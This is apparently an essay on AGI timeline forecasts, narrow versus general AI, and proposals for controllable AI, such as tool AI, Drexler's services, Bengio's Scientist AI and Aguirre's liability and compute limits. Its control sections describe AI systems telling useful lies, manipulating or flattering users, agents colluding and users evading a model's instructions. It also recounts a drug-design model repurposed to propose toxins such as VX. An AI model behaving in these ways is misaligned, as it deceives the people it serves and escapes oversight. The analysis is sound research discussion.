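People who expect human-level AI within a few years mostly rely on measured trends, such as the rise in scores on Epoch AI's main index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 was above that trend. The index is good evidence that progress has not stalled, but forecasters can't use it to predict when AGI will arrive, because nobody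 knows what score a system of human ability would get.

METR, a research group that tests AI agents, uses a measure that is easier to compare with human work. It times experts on a range of software tasks, then finds a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. On April 20, 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

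In April, Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of about one year, down from his earlier figure of three years. If a year is 2,000 working hours, the horizon has to grow from 3.1 hours to 2,000, which takes a little over nine doublings. Kokotajlo estimated that it was doubling every four months. METR's original estimate, in 2025, was about seven months. Starting from May 2026, these figures give the dates below.

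| Horizon needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2031 |
| 3 working years | Around the end of 2029 | Autumn 2032 |

Tripling the requirement adds only six to eleven months, so the date depends more on the pace of the doublings than on the exact target. Kokotajlo predicts an earlier date than any of these, mainly because he expects the doublings to speed up.

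Lifland and colleagues admit that this method has "huge weaknesses". People disagree strongly about whether the trend will accelerate, and perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. Lifland and colleagues now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast, and the extra 0.5 doubled every six months, they would be working 2, 3, 5 and then 9 times as fast within two years. The speed-up is closer to what matters, but it is harder to measure than a test score, and engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them.

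The third argument is that AI has begun to do AI research, so progress could become self-reinforcing. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects other signs. In April, Claude Mythos made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the previous year's models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

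Many AI developers agree that human-level AI may be near. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies stated that those companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". These employees know the internal systems better than outsiders do, but their companies also attract people who believe human-level AI is near.

Anthropic's 26% figure is based on ratings by the company's own models, and AI leading a quarter of the work does not make progress a quarter faster. Suppose a project consists of equally long steps that must be done one after another, and AI does 26% of them instantly. The other 74% take as long as before, so the project goes at most 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If AI did 90% of the steps instantly, the project would go at most ten times as fast. Each remaining human step therefore matters more as AI takes over the others, and the largest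 gains would come only near full automation.

### The case for a longer one

AI has improved partly because companies have spent far more on it each year, which they can't do forever. A company that tripled its spending on training every year would go from $1 billion to $243 billion in five years. Chips are a limit too. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Text is also running short. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, a hundred times as much computing power calls for ten times as much text, and in 2024 Epoch AI expected developers to use up the public supply of human writing between 2026 and 2032.

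*From AGI to ASI* (2026) acknowledges that the current approach could reach its natural limits by the end of the decade, and that AGI may take longer than a few years. It also describes a limit on self-improvement. In most fields, each advance takes more research than the last. If AI doubles the amount of research but the next advance needs twice as much, progress continues at the same speed.

None of these limits has stopped progress so far. The four sources of improvement that Todd expected to last until 2028 are all still working: larger models, training by trial and error, more computing time per answer, and better software around the model. Training on problems also reduces the need for human text, but only in subjects where a program can check the answers.

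That leaves the open-ended work that models still do badly, including much of AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that researchers must manage unclear goals and may wait a long time to learn whether a new method made a model better. More AI researchers would not shorten an experiment that has to run for a month, although they might choose better experiments.

Forecasters were doubtful about an explosion in AI progress even before these limits began to show. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, whose typical estimates of the chance that the pace of AI progress would triple by 2029 ranged from 8% to 20%. The sample was very small, and the survey is now more than a year old.

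In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume it will end in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that can be checked and on open-ended ones, and think that how quickly AI has effects will depend on people and organisations. A hospital can buy a diagnostic program in a day, but may need years to settle who is liable for mistakes, retrain its staff and reorganise its wards.

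Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The lack of large effects on employment and GDP so far supports their view, though the rapid growth in AI companies' revenue is some evidence against it. Their argument also has limited bearing on when AGI will arrive, because a machine could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition while most employers were still deciding whether to use it.

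### Facts and definitions

Some of these forecasts are compatible because they predict different things. Kokotajlo's 2028 forecast is for AI that can replace software engineers at an AI company, while the expert panel's 2050 forecast is for AI that beats top professionals in every desk job at a limited price. The 69-year gap between AI Impacts' dates for tasks and occupations also isn't evidence of a dispute about technology, since the same group of researchers gave both dates.

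In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his yearly *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027", but he didn't say what would count as AGI. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), asks how anyone will grade it. Benaich grades his own predictions each year, and he judged two of his previous ten right, five partly right and three wrong.

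Other disagreements are about facts, and new evidence can settle them. Forecasters differ over whether the fast trend since 2024 will last, whether skill at checkable problems will spread to open-ended work, and how much faster research will go once AI does most of it. On the first question, the expert panel expected much slower progress than the trend suggests. The median expert expected a model to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. Claude Mythos managed 3.1 hours in May 2026, and if the horizon doubles every seven months, it would reach eight hours by early 2027.

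## Is narrow AI more useful than human-like AI?

Even if human-level AI is only a few years away, a more limited machine might be more useful. The practical argument is that a system with a single job can do it better and more cheaply, and is easier to test. The economic argument is that AI should help people do new things instead of copying what they already do. A person can accept either argument without the other, since a narrow system such as a cheque reader can replace a clerk, and a general chatbot can help a clerk with work that used to be too hard.

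### One job at a time

In *Smart Tools*, Nilsson (2013) used that term for the AI programs that doctors, scientists, engineers and business people use in their daily work, usually as parts of larger systems. A buyer who knows what a program is for can test it on past cases and measure how often it is wrong. A general model has no single error rate, because the rate depends on what users ask for, which includes many things nobody has tested.

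Narrow programs can also require far less computation. LeNet-5, a digit-reading network from 1998, uses fewer than a million operations to read a digit, while GPT-3 uses about 350 billion to produce one token.

Narrow AI is also simpler to approve. For example, in a pilot that began in Utah in October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

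A regulator can learn a good deal from those numbers because the cases are so similar. As a rule of thumb, if *n* cases contain no serious mistakes, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. A clean record would suggest a rate below 3% after 100 patients and below 0.6% after 500. For the same assurance about a general medical assistant, the regulator would need hundreds of checks on each kind of decision the assistant could make. Even 500 checks would probably miss a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, and missing it matters less for acne cream than for chemotherapy. The pilot is too new to show whether patients do well.

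Narrow AI also makes it easier to know whom to hold responsible for mistakes. If a general chatbot gives bad advice about a rash, its developer may reply that nobody should have used it for medicine, and the company that put it in a health app may blame the developer. In Utah, by contrast, a single company offers the service for a stated purpose.

### What a mistake costs

Whether a specialised AI system is worth buying instead of a general one depends on how often each is wrong, what a mistake costs and what it costs to check the output. Suppose a company wants software to copy details from suppliers' invoices into its accounts, and can either buy a specialised program or adapt a general model. The figures in this example are invented.

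| | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | £60,000 | £5,000 |
| Running cost per invoice | £0.01 | £0.05 |
| Error rate | 0.5% | 2% |

A clerk can check an invoice for £1 and catches 90% of the errors. The cost of each invoice, apart from set-up, is then:

running cost + checking cost + (error rate × share of errors missed × cost of an error)

If an error costs £200, the generalist costs £0.05 + 2% × £200 = £4.05 per invoice without checks. With checks it costs £0.05 + £1 + (2% × 10% × £200) = £1.45, so paying the clerk to check its work saves money. The specialist costs £1.01 without checks and £1.11 with them, so checking its work would waste money. The next table gives the cheaper choice for each system and the number of invoices at which the specialist's savings cover its extra £55,000 set-up cost.

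| Cost of an error | Specialist | Generalist | Specialist wins above |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | £0.11, unchecked | £0.45, unchecked | 162,000 invoices |
| £200 | £1.01, unchecked | £1.45, checked | 125,000 invoices |
| £2,000 | £2.01, checked | £5.05, checked | 18,000 invoices |

The specialist model therefore suits a company with many invoices or very expensive mistakes. A small firm whose mistakes cost little is better off with the general model, even though it is wrong four times as often.

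This assumes that the invoices resemble the ones in the specialist's tests. Suppose 3% of them don't, perhaps because they are handwritten or in Portuguese, and the specialist gets half of those wrong. Its overall error rate is then 97% × 0.5% + 3% × 50%, or almost exactly 2%. If the generalist is as accurate on the unusual invoices as on the rest, the specialist loses its advantage in accuracy. It can keep most of that advantage if it detects the unusual invoices and passes them to a clerk. Paying the clerk £3 for each of these adds 9p to the average cost per invoice. If each error costs £20, the total is about 20p per invoice, less than half the generalist's 45p.

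### Licklider's division of labour

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who later ran ARPA's computing office, proposed much the same arrangement before most narrow AI existed. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), he wanted people to set the goals, suggest hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. People would also handle very unlikely situations. He pointed out that the combined probability of such situations is often too large to neglect.

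His evidence was a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957. He spent about 85% of what he regarded as thinking time getting ready to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then needed only seconds to see what he wanted to know. He admitted also choosing problems partly by how much clerical work they would take. If a computer had done all the preparation instantly, he would have had nearly seven times as much time for the rest. One man's diary is slight evidence, though the pattern is familiar in office work.

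Licklider conceded that machines might eventually do most thinking without people, and he cited an Air Force study that expected them to do much military problem-solving by 1980. His argument was about the period before machines could do this, which he thought might last 10 years or 500. Language models have since taken over some of the work he gave to people, such as suggesting hypotheses and remembering who wrote what. But in Epoch AI's tests in late 2026, they still had trouble picking out the findings that mattered, a judgment he had also left to people.

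### The Turing Trap

Licklider wanted to improve thinking, and Brynjolfsson (2022), a Stanford economist, added an argument about power in *The Turing Trap*. He distinguishes automation, in which a machine replaces a worker, from augmentation, in which it lets the worker do more. He writes of "human-like" rather than "human-level" AI because "human-level" implies that intelligence lies on a single scale.

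The trap works roughly like this:

1. A worker whose knowledge an employer needs can ask for higher pay and some say in decisions. The employer can't own what is in the worker's head.
2. Once a machine can do the same work, its owner controls the knowledge and the worker has much less to bargain with.
3. A government could still tax the owners and share out the gains. But the people who received the money would depend on the owners' consent, since they would no longer supply anything the owners needed.
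4. Wealth brings political influence, so those who had lost their economic power would struggle to win it back by voting.

Brynjolfsson also thinks copying people creates less value than helping them. He imagines that engineers 3,500 years ago had automated every job in Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and free pottery, but their health and living standards would have been far below ours, because most of the value created since then came from goods and services that didn't exist yet. Jet engines made pilots far more productive, and the number of pilots grew because more people wanted to fly.

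In his view, too many people have reasons to prefer automation. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible. Managers find it easier to give an existing task to a machine than to reorganise the business. American tax law also favours machines. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on income from work and 20% on long-term capital gains. He would remove such incentives rather than slow the technology down.

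Automation and augmentation are hard to tell apart. According to You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Turing Trap*, the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied that "one person's substitute is another's complement". A translation program takes work from translators but helps a small exporter who could never afford to hire one. Brynjolfsson himself doubted that officials could sort technologies into the two groups in advance, so he preferred broad incentives to rules about particular products.

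His argument also supports narrow AI less directly than it may seem, because narrow systems replace people too. A bank that buys cheque readers needs fewer clerks. But those clerks can learn another job, whereas a machine that could learn any desk job might soon do the new one as well. Simon argued in 1960 that comparative advantage would still leave people with work, but it doesn't guarantee good pay.

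Brynjolfsson's contrast between copying people and surpassing them is less convincing now. Language models began by imitating human writing, and they now help prove theorems that no one had managed to prove.

### Many goals instead of one

Brynjolfsson wanted AI researchers to aim at abilities that people lack. In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors object to having any single aim for the field. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

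- *Illusion of consensus*: people use the same word for different goals and believe they agree.
- *Supercharging bad science*: a vague goal leads to claims that no experiment could refute, such as that a model which links objects to their surroundings has "imagination".
- *Presuming value-neutrality*: researchers treat the choice of which abilities count as purely technical, when it depends on what people value.
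- *Goal lottery*: luck, money or prestige decides which goals researchers adopt. The race for top benchmark scores is an example.
- *Generality debt*: developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for and how to test it.
- *Normalized exclusion*: the people whom AI affects, experts in other fields and researchers without huge computers have little say in its goals.

As a remedy, they propose that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once and let more people help choose them. This would mean, for example, spreading computing power over a variety of projects instead of putting most of it into AGI.

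They also answer people who would keep AGI as the goal but define it better. They accept that a careful account, such as the one by Morris and colleagues, avoids some of the traps, and that another might avoid more. But people like AGI as a goal largely because it offers one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think that, given the term's reputation, even a careful definition would add to the hype. If the field must have one goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings".

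That last suggestion is at least as vague as AGI, and people disagree about what benefits them. Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors reply that researchers have established ways to test whether a product meets its users' needs. This is true of a particular product, but those tests rely on the product's specific goal, not on the general aim of benefiting people.

Some of the traps also affect narrow research. Image recognition researchers were competing for benchmark scores long before companies adopted AGI as a goal. The example given for the goal lottery is the long neglect of neural networks while industry put its money into expert systems, which were narrow. This history is better evidence for pursuing a variety of goals than for pursuing narrow ones, and a field with many goals would still have room for some people who wanted to build a general machine.

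### Where specialists lead

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, is probably the best example of what researchers can achieve by pursuing a specific goal. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. In a 2020 contest to predict shapes that experimenters had found but not yet published, AlphaFold's typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method (Jumper et al., 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*).

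DeepMind and a European research institute then put more than 200 million predicted structures online for free, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold predicts floppy parts of proteins poorly and reveals little about how proteins move, but it gives each part of a prediction a confidence score, so biologists know where to check. It fits Brynjolfsson's idea of augmentation well, since no biologist could have worked out 200 million structures by hand.

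DeepMind's hurricane model is another success. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, and that the US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), Michael Lowry compared it with the centre's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to September 6. The model predicted storms' paths better at every forecast length he compared, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well.

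Part of one season is a small sample, but the result still counts against the idea that a person and a machine together always beat the machine alone, because the centre's forecasters could consult AI models for those forecasts. They might have done better, at least on paths, by following this model more closely. Forecasters are still useful for the decisions that follow a forecast, such as which towns to warn.

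Both programs had decades of precise records to learn from, and researchers can soon check a new prediction against experiments or the actual weather. Few jobs offer both such detailed records and such quick checks.

### A narrow layer over a general model

Medical diagnosis was the leading example of narrow AI in MYCIN's day, but Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is only partly narrow. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an "orchestrator", a layer of instructions that makes an ordinary language model act as a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diseases, one picks tests, one looks for evidence against the most likely one, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the others' work for errors.

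They tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and has to ask a second program for everything else, with a specific request for each examination finding or test result. The researchers add up the price of the tests. This is harder than a written exam, where the important facts are already on the page. The figures below are for OpenAI's o3 model.

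| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the orchestrator, saving money | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 with the orchestrator, seeking accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy came from the general model. The narrow layer's main benefit was that it could cut the cost by about 70% without losing accuracy. But it helped weaker models more, and it raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies.

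The doctors' score was unfairly low. Kantrowitz notes in *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman* (2025) that they couldn't search the web or talk to colleagues. In the version of the study that *Science* published in October 2026, doctors could use reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that they were right in 36% of the hard cases, compared with 83% for the system, and in 47% of more typical emergency cases, compared with 80%.

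In *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* ("Microsoft says its AI outperforms doctors' diagnoses in complex cases"), Сизов (2026) points out that the study didn't include the specialists or teams who usually handle such hard cases. He adds that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models. The cases were also simulations, so they can't show whether patients would recover faster. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the researchers will next test the system on patients in the emergency waiting room of a Boston hospital.

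A general model without Microsoft's layer has already done well on records from that hospital. In a study that *Science* published in April 2026, a preview of OpenAI's o1 gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for doctors, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Smithsonian Magazine notes that the comparison used only written records, whereas a doctor at the bedside can also see how ill a patient looks.

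Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a case in which the model connected a patient's symptoms with a history of lupus, an immune disease that can inflame the heart. A program limited to heart disease might have missed the connection.

### General models catch up

The lupus case illustrates a weakness that even Brynjolfsson concedes. Specialized systems often make rapid progress on narrow tasks, he writes, but "founder when unexpected problems or unusual circumstances arise". General models also take less work to adapt, since a new task may need only a new prompt.

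General models also improve quickly. In 2023 Google gave a general model extra medical training to make Med-PaLM 2, which got 86.5% on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Later that year Nori and other Microsoft researchers got 90.2% from GPT-4, which had no such extra training, mainly by giving it better prompts (*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*). Sutton's bitter lesson gives reason to expect more cases like this, at least where a specialist model's advantage comes from knowledge its makers built in.

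A company that buys a specialist risks this happening to it. In the invoice example, if a new general model matched the specialist's 0.5% error rate, the specialist would save only the 4p difference in running cost per invoice. The company would then need to process 1.4 million invoices to recover the extra £55,000.

But general models also make specialists cheaper to build, because they can write much of the software. If coding agents cut the specialist's set-up cost to £15,000, and the generalist still makes errors on 2% of invoices, at £20 each, the specialist becomes the cheaper option after about 29,000 invoices instead of 162,000.

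Narrow AI should keep its advantage longest where the useful data are measurements rather than words, as with storms and protein structures, or where a program has to be very fast or cheap. But general models are starting to do some of this work too. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models could design new proteins, a job that usually needs specialised biology models, by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, some of GPT-6.2's designs appeared to bind to each of five target molecules.

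UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026) reports that about 11% of the designs bound to their targets. A laboratory can tolerate that success rate, which would be unacceptable for prescriptions, because it can make many designs and discard the failures. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a batch of 20 has about a 90% chance of containing at least one that does. The result can't be credited to general models alone, because specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates.

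### Specialised programs as tools

In 1995, Nilsson predicted that a general program would use specialised ones as tools. OpenAI's protein work resembles this combination, and so does the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped to find in the autumn. Mathematicians trust that proof because Lean, a much narrower program, verified every step.

The arrangement would also suit the invoice company. A general model could read each invoice, send the ordinary 97% to the specialist and handle the unusual 3% itself. If it sorted them perfectly, the overall error rate would be about 0.55%. If each error cost £20, each invoice would cost about 17p, compared with 41p for the specialist alone and 45p for the generalist alone. The company would have to pay for both systems, and the saving would shrink if the general model often sent invoices to the wrong system.

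In Microsoft's system the roles are reversed, with a narrow layer directing a general model. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Kantrowitz that companies will add value through the narrow layer as the models become interchangeable. He has such a layer to sell, and his system's results only partly support him, since the stronger models accounted for much of its accuracy. But a hospital that has to pay for every scan may care more about the money the system saves than about its accuracy.

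Combining a narrow system with a general one loses some of the narrow system's advantages. A regulator who has approved a program for calculating drug doses has not approved the general model that decides when to use it and what to do with the answer. Utah's approach could still work in that case, because it limits what the whole system may prescribe. The short list of acne treatments sets the same limit on a general model as on a few hundred hand-written rules.

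## Is narrow AI easier to control?

People can control an AI system if it stays within its assigned task, they can predict and check what it does, and they can correct it or switch it off. Utah's acne pilot meets these conditions fairly well. The system can prescribe only from a short list, doctors review its decisions, and patients could go back to seeing a doctor if the state ended the pilot.

Making an AI system narrow helps with each part of control but doesn't guarantee any of them. Some of the best-known proposals for controllable AI would limit what the system does or aims at, while letting it know about everything.

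### What narrowness secures

Narrowness makes a system easier to control mainly by keeping it within its task. A system that reads cheques may mistake a 1 for a 7, but it can't open an account or write to a customer, because it can only output digits.

Narrow systems are also easier to check, since people can test them on many similar cases, but the tests have to measure the right thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs, as a stand-in for illness. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. The researchers calculated that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

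The program stayed within its task, but its developers had given it the wrong one. Its narrowness made the fault easier to find, because the researchers had a single score to compare with patients' health records. They could also try out a better target.

A narrow system is usually easier to switch off because less depends on it, but someone still has to notice a problem in time. In 2012 a faulty trading program cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The program was ordinary software, far simpler than a language model, but it traded faster than the staff could work out what was wrong.

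Control also doesn't prevent misuse by the person who has it. In 2022 researchers at a small American drug company described how they had turned a program for inventing medicines into one for inventing poisons. The program normally marked down molecules it predicted would be toxic. The researchers reversed that part of the score, and in under six hours the program proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. They made none of them, but a less scrupulous user would have had the same control over the program.

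### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky (2012), who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, an assessment of the institute now called MIRI. The institute expected a future AGI to pursue some goal with overwhelming power, and it hoped to work out a safe goal. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the design. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

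He preferred software that works like Google Maps. In his account, a tool and an agent share the first step and differ in the second:

1. The program calculates which action would best achieve what the user asked for, using a fixed set of data.
2. A tool shows the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives. An agent carries the action out.

A driver who dislikes the route Google Maps suggests can change the settings and ask again. The program has no reason to mislead the driver, because nothing in it depends on whether the driver accepts the route. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate choosing an action from carrying it out in almost any software, so even a superhuman, completely general AI could run as a tool. If it needed more data, it could recommend collecting it and leave the decision to people.

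Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that most of the difficulty was in the "show the user" step. Deep Blue's full reason for a chess move was a tree of billions of positions, which nobody could read. If a far more capable program proposed a DNA sequence that would cure cancer, biologists might have no way to confirm the claim.

Designers could require explanations that people understand. But the program would then have to choose between explanations by predicting how people would react, and it would need a standard for a good reaction. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the disease is gone at no cost. Rewarding accurate predictions wouldn't rule out this answer, because the prediction comes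 true, and if the designers reward good results instead, the program may do better by telling a useful lie.

He also denied that tools were the natural form of software. A car's stability control brakes a wheel without the driver's approval, because the driver would respond too late.

Evidence from language models supports both Karnofsky and Yudkowsky to some extent. The same model can advise or act, depending on the program around it, much as Karnofsky expected. But developers train models partly to give answers that people rate highly, and the models often flatter their users. Yudkowsky's objection is weakest when users can easily check the answer. A driver soon finds out if a road is closed, and a laboratory can test whether a protein binds to its target.

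### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many limited systems could together do what one general agent would. He called this "comprehensive AI services". On the online forum LessWrong, a service means an AI system that does a limited job with limited running time and resources.

His main example is translation. A superb translator might need to know a lot of chemistry, history and psychology. But each job is only to turn one text into another, and the system has no aim that carries over to the next job. It would gain nothing by acquiring money or preventing people from switching it off. If developers also train it to be fast and cheap to run, they discourage any computation that doesn't improve the translation.

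The services become comprehensive because some of them make new services. Suppose a city wants a program to schedule repairs to its water pipes:

1. One service interprets the request and asks the city's engineers for missing details.
2. A second suggests designs, and the engineers choose one.
3. Others build the program and test it on past repairs.
4. The finished program goes to work, and a monitoring service collects its mistakes for the developers of the next version.

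The scheduling program doesn't rewrite itself, so people run the same version they tested. AI systems could likewise improve AI methods without rewriting themselves, so Drexler thinks even very fast progress would not require an agent that redesigns itself.

He acknowledges that such services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and that researchers need to study how a collection of services might start to behave like an agent. For example, a company might use one service to set sales targets, another to write advertisements and a third to buy advertising space. Each has a limited job, but together they could pursue growth in ways no manager has reviewed.

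Companies have since found it easier to train one general model and adapt it to each job than to build thousands of separate systems. A language model can still provide a limited service, such as translating a page. But unlike a program that can only translate, it may also be able to write malicious software. If only its instructions forbid this, a clever user may find a way around them.

### Bengio's predictor without goals

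Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build a system that estimates what is true and has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this system Scientist AI. The paper argues that people could lose control of a system only if it has intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals, meaning that it favours some outcomes over others. According to the paper, removing any one of these would prevent most of the danger.

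On this account, narrow AI is safer because its intelligence is limited. A self-driving car, for example, knows and can do little besides driving. Bengio and colleagues accept that such agents might be safe enough to use, though they warn that several of them could collude. Because Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, they instead remove its goals and restrict it to answering questions.

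One part of the system generates theories that would explain the data. Another part estimates how likely a statement is to be true by averaging over those theories. As in Legg and Hutter's formula, each extra bit in a theory's description halves its initial weight. If two theories fit the evidence about a new chemical equally well, and one takes 10 bits to write down and the other 12, their weights are 80% and 20%.

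| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm it predicts | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits long | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| 12 bits long | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| **Average** | | | **10.8%** |

A system that relied on the likelier theory alone would report a 1% chance of harm and might let a factory go ahead.

The design also separates "someone wrote that the chemical is safe" from "the chemical is safe". A language model learns to write what people would write, and may also pick up their aims. Scientist AI would instead try to explain why someone wrote the sentence, since the writer might be right, mistaken or paid by the factory.

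Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, add a mathematical argument. Their main requirement is that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. Without that reward, training doesn't push the predictor towards flattery or manipulation. It could still become dangerous by accident, but they prove that this is unlikely under certain assumptions, because serious harm would require it to underestimate danger consistently across many questions. In a much simpler case than theirs, if a disaster required 20 particular wrong answers, each with an independent chance of one in ten, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰.

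As a further precaution, the system compares the risk of answering with the risk of staying silent. It measures each risk by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of harm. If answering raises that probability from 0.01% to 0.1%, the log-odds rise by about 2.3. The system withholds the answer if the rise exceeds a threshold that people have to choose.

The proof depends on parts that don't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues state what a method for separating claims from facts must achieve, but they don't supply one. Their predictor is also limited by its evidence, so it could miss a danger that the data give no sign of. LawZero, Bengio's non-profit organisation, adds in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off mistakes or larger agents that contain the predictor. LawZero also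 states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That would be a remarkable result, but confirming it would take experiments on a large working system.

### Aguirre's triple limit

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would rely on law as well as design. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the worst dangers come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. To discourage companies from building such systems, he would make the companies liable for any harm the systems cause. He would treat systems that lack one of the three properties more leniently.

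| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Legal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | High | Low | High | Existing rules for cars |
| Expert chatbot that only answers | Low | High | High | Ordinary liability |
| Personal assistant of modest ability | High | High | Low | Ordinary liability |
| Full AGI | High | High | High | Strict liability, and strict proof of safety |

Under the strict liability Aguirre proposes, a developer would have to pay for harm even if it took care, whereas under ordinary liability an injured person usually has to show that the developer was careless. Aguirre would also make every company involved in producing the system liable for the harm and, in some cases, hold executives criminally responsible. A developer could escape strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

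Aguirre would add limits on computing power to prevent superintelligence. The computation used to produce any model's output could not exceed 10²⁷ operations at first, over 3,000 times what GPT-3's training needed, and no model could run faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. AI chips could enforce the limits by requiring a new electronic licence periodically. A regulator could then switch off a model by refusing to renew the licence, even if the model's developer was unable or unwilling to switch it off. He thinks this is practical because very few companies can make the chips or the machines that etch them.

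The limits on computation would soon become ineffective if developers kept finding ways to get the same performance with less of it. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that needs ten times the permitted amount today would fit under the limit in about two and a half years. The limit would have to keep falling, and might eventually apply to ordinary computers.

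His three properties are also harder to regulate than a quantity of computation. There is no agreed measure of generality, and autonomy can change after the sale. For example, a customer could buy a passive chatbot and then connect it to email and bank accounts.

### Would tools stay tools?

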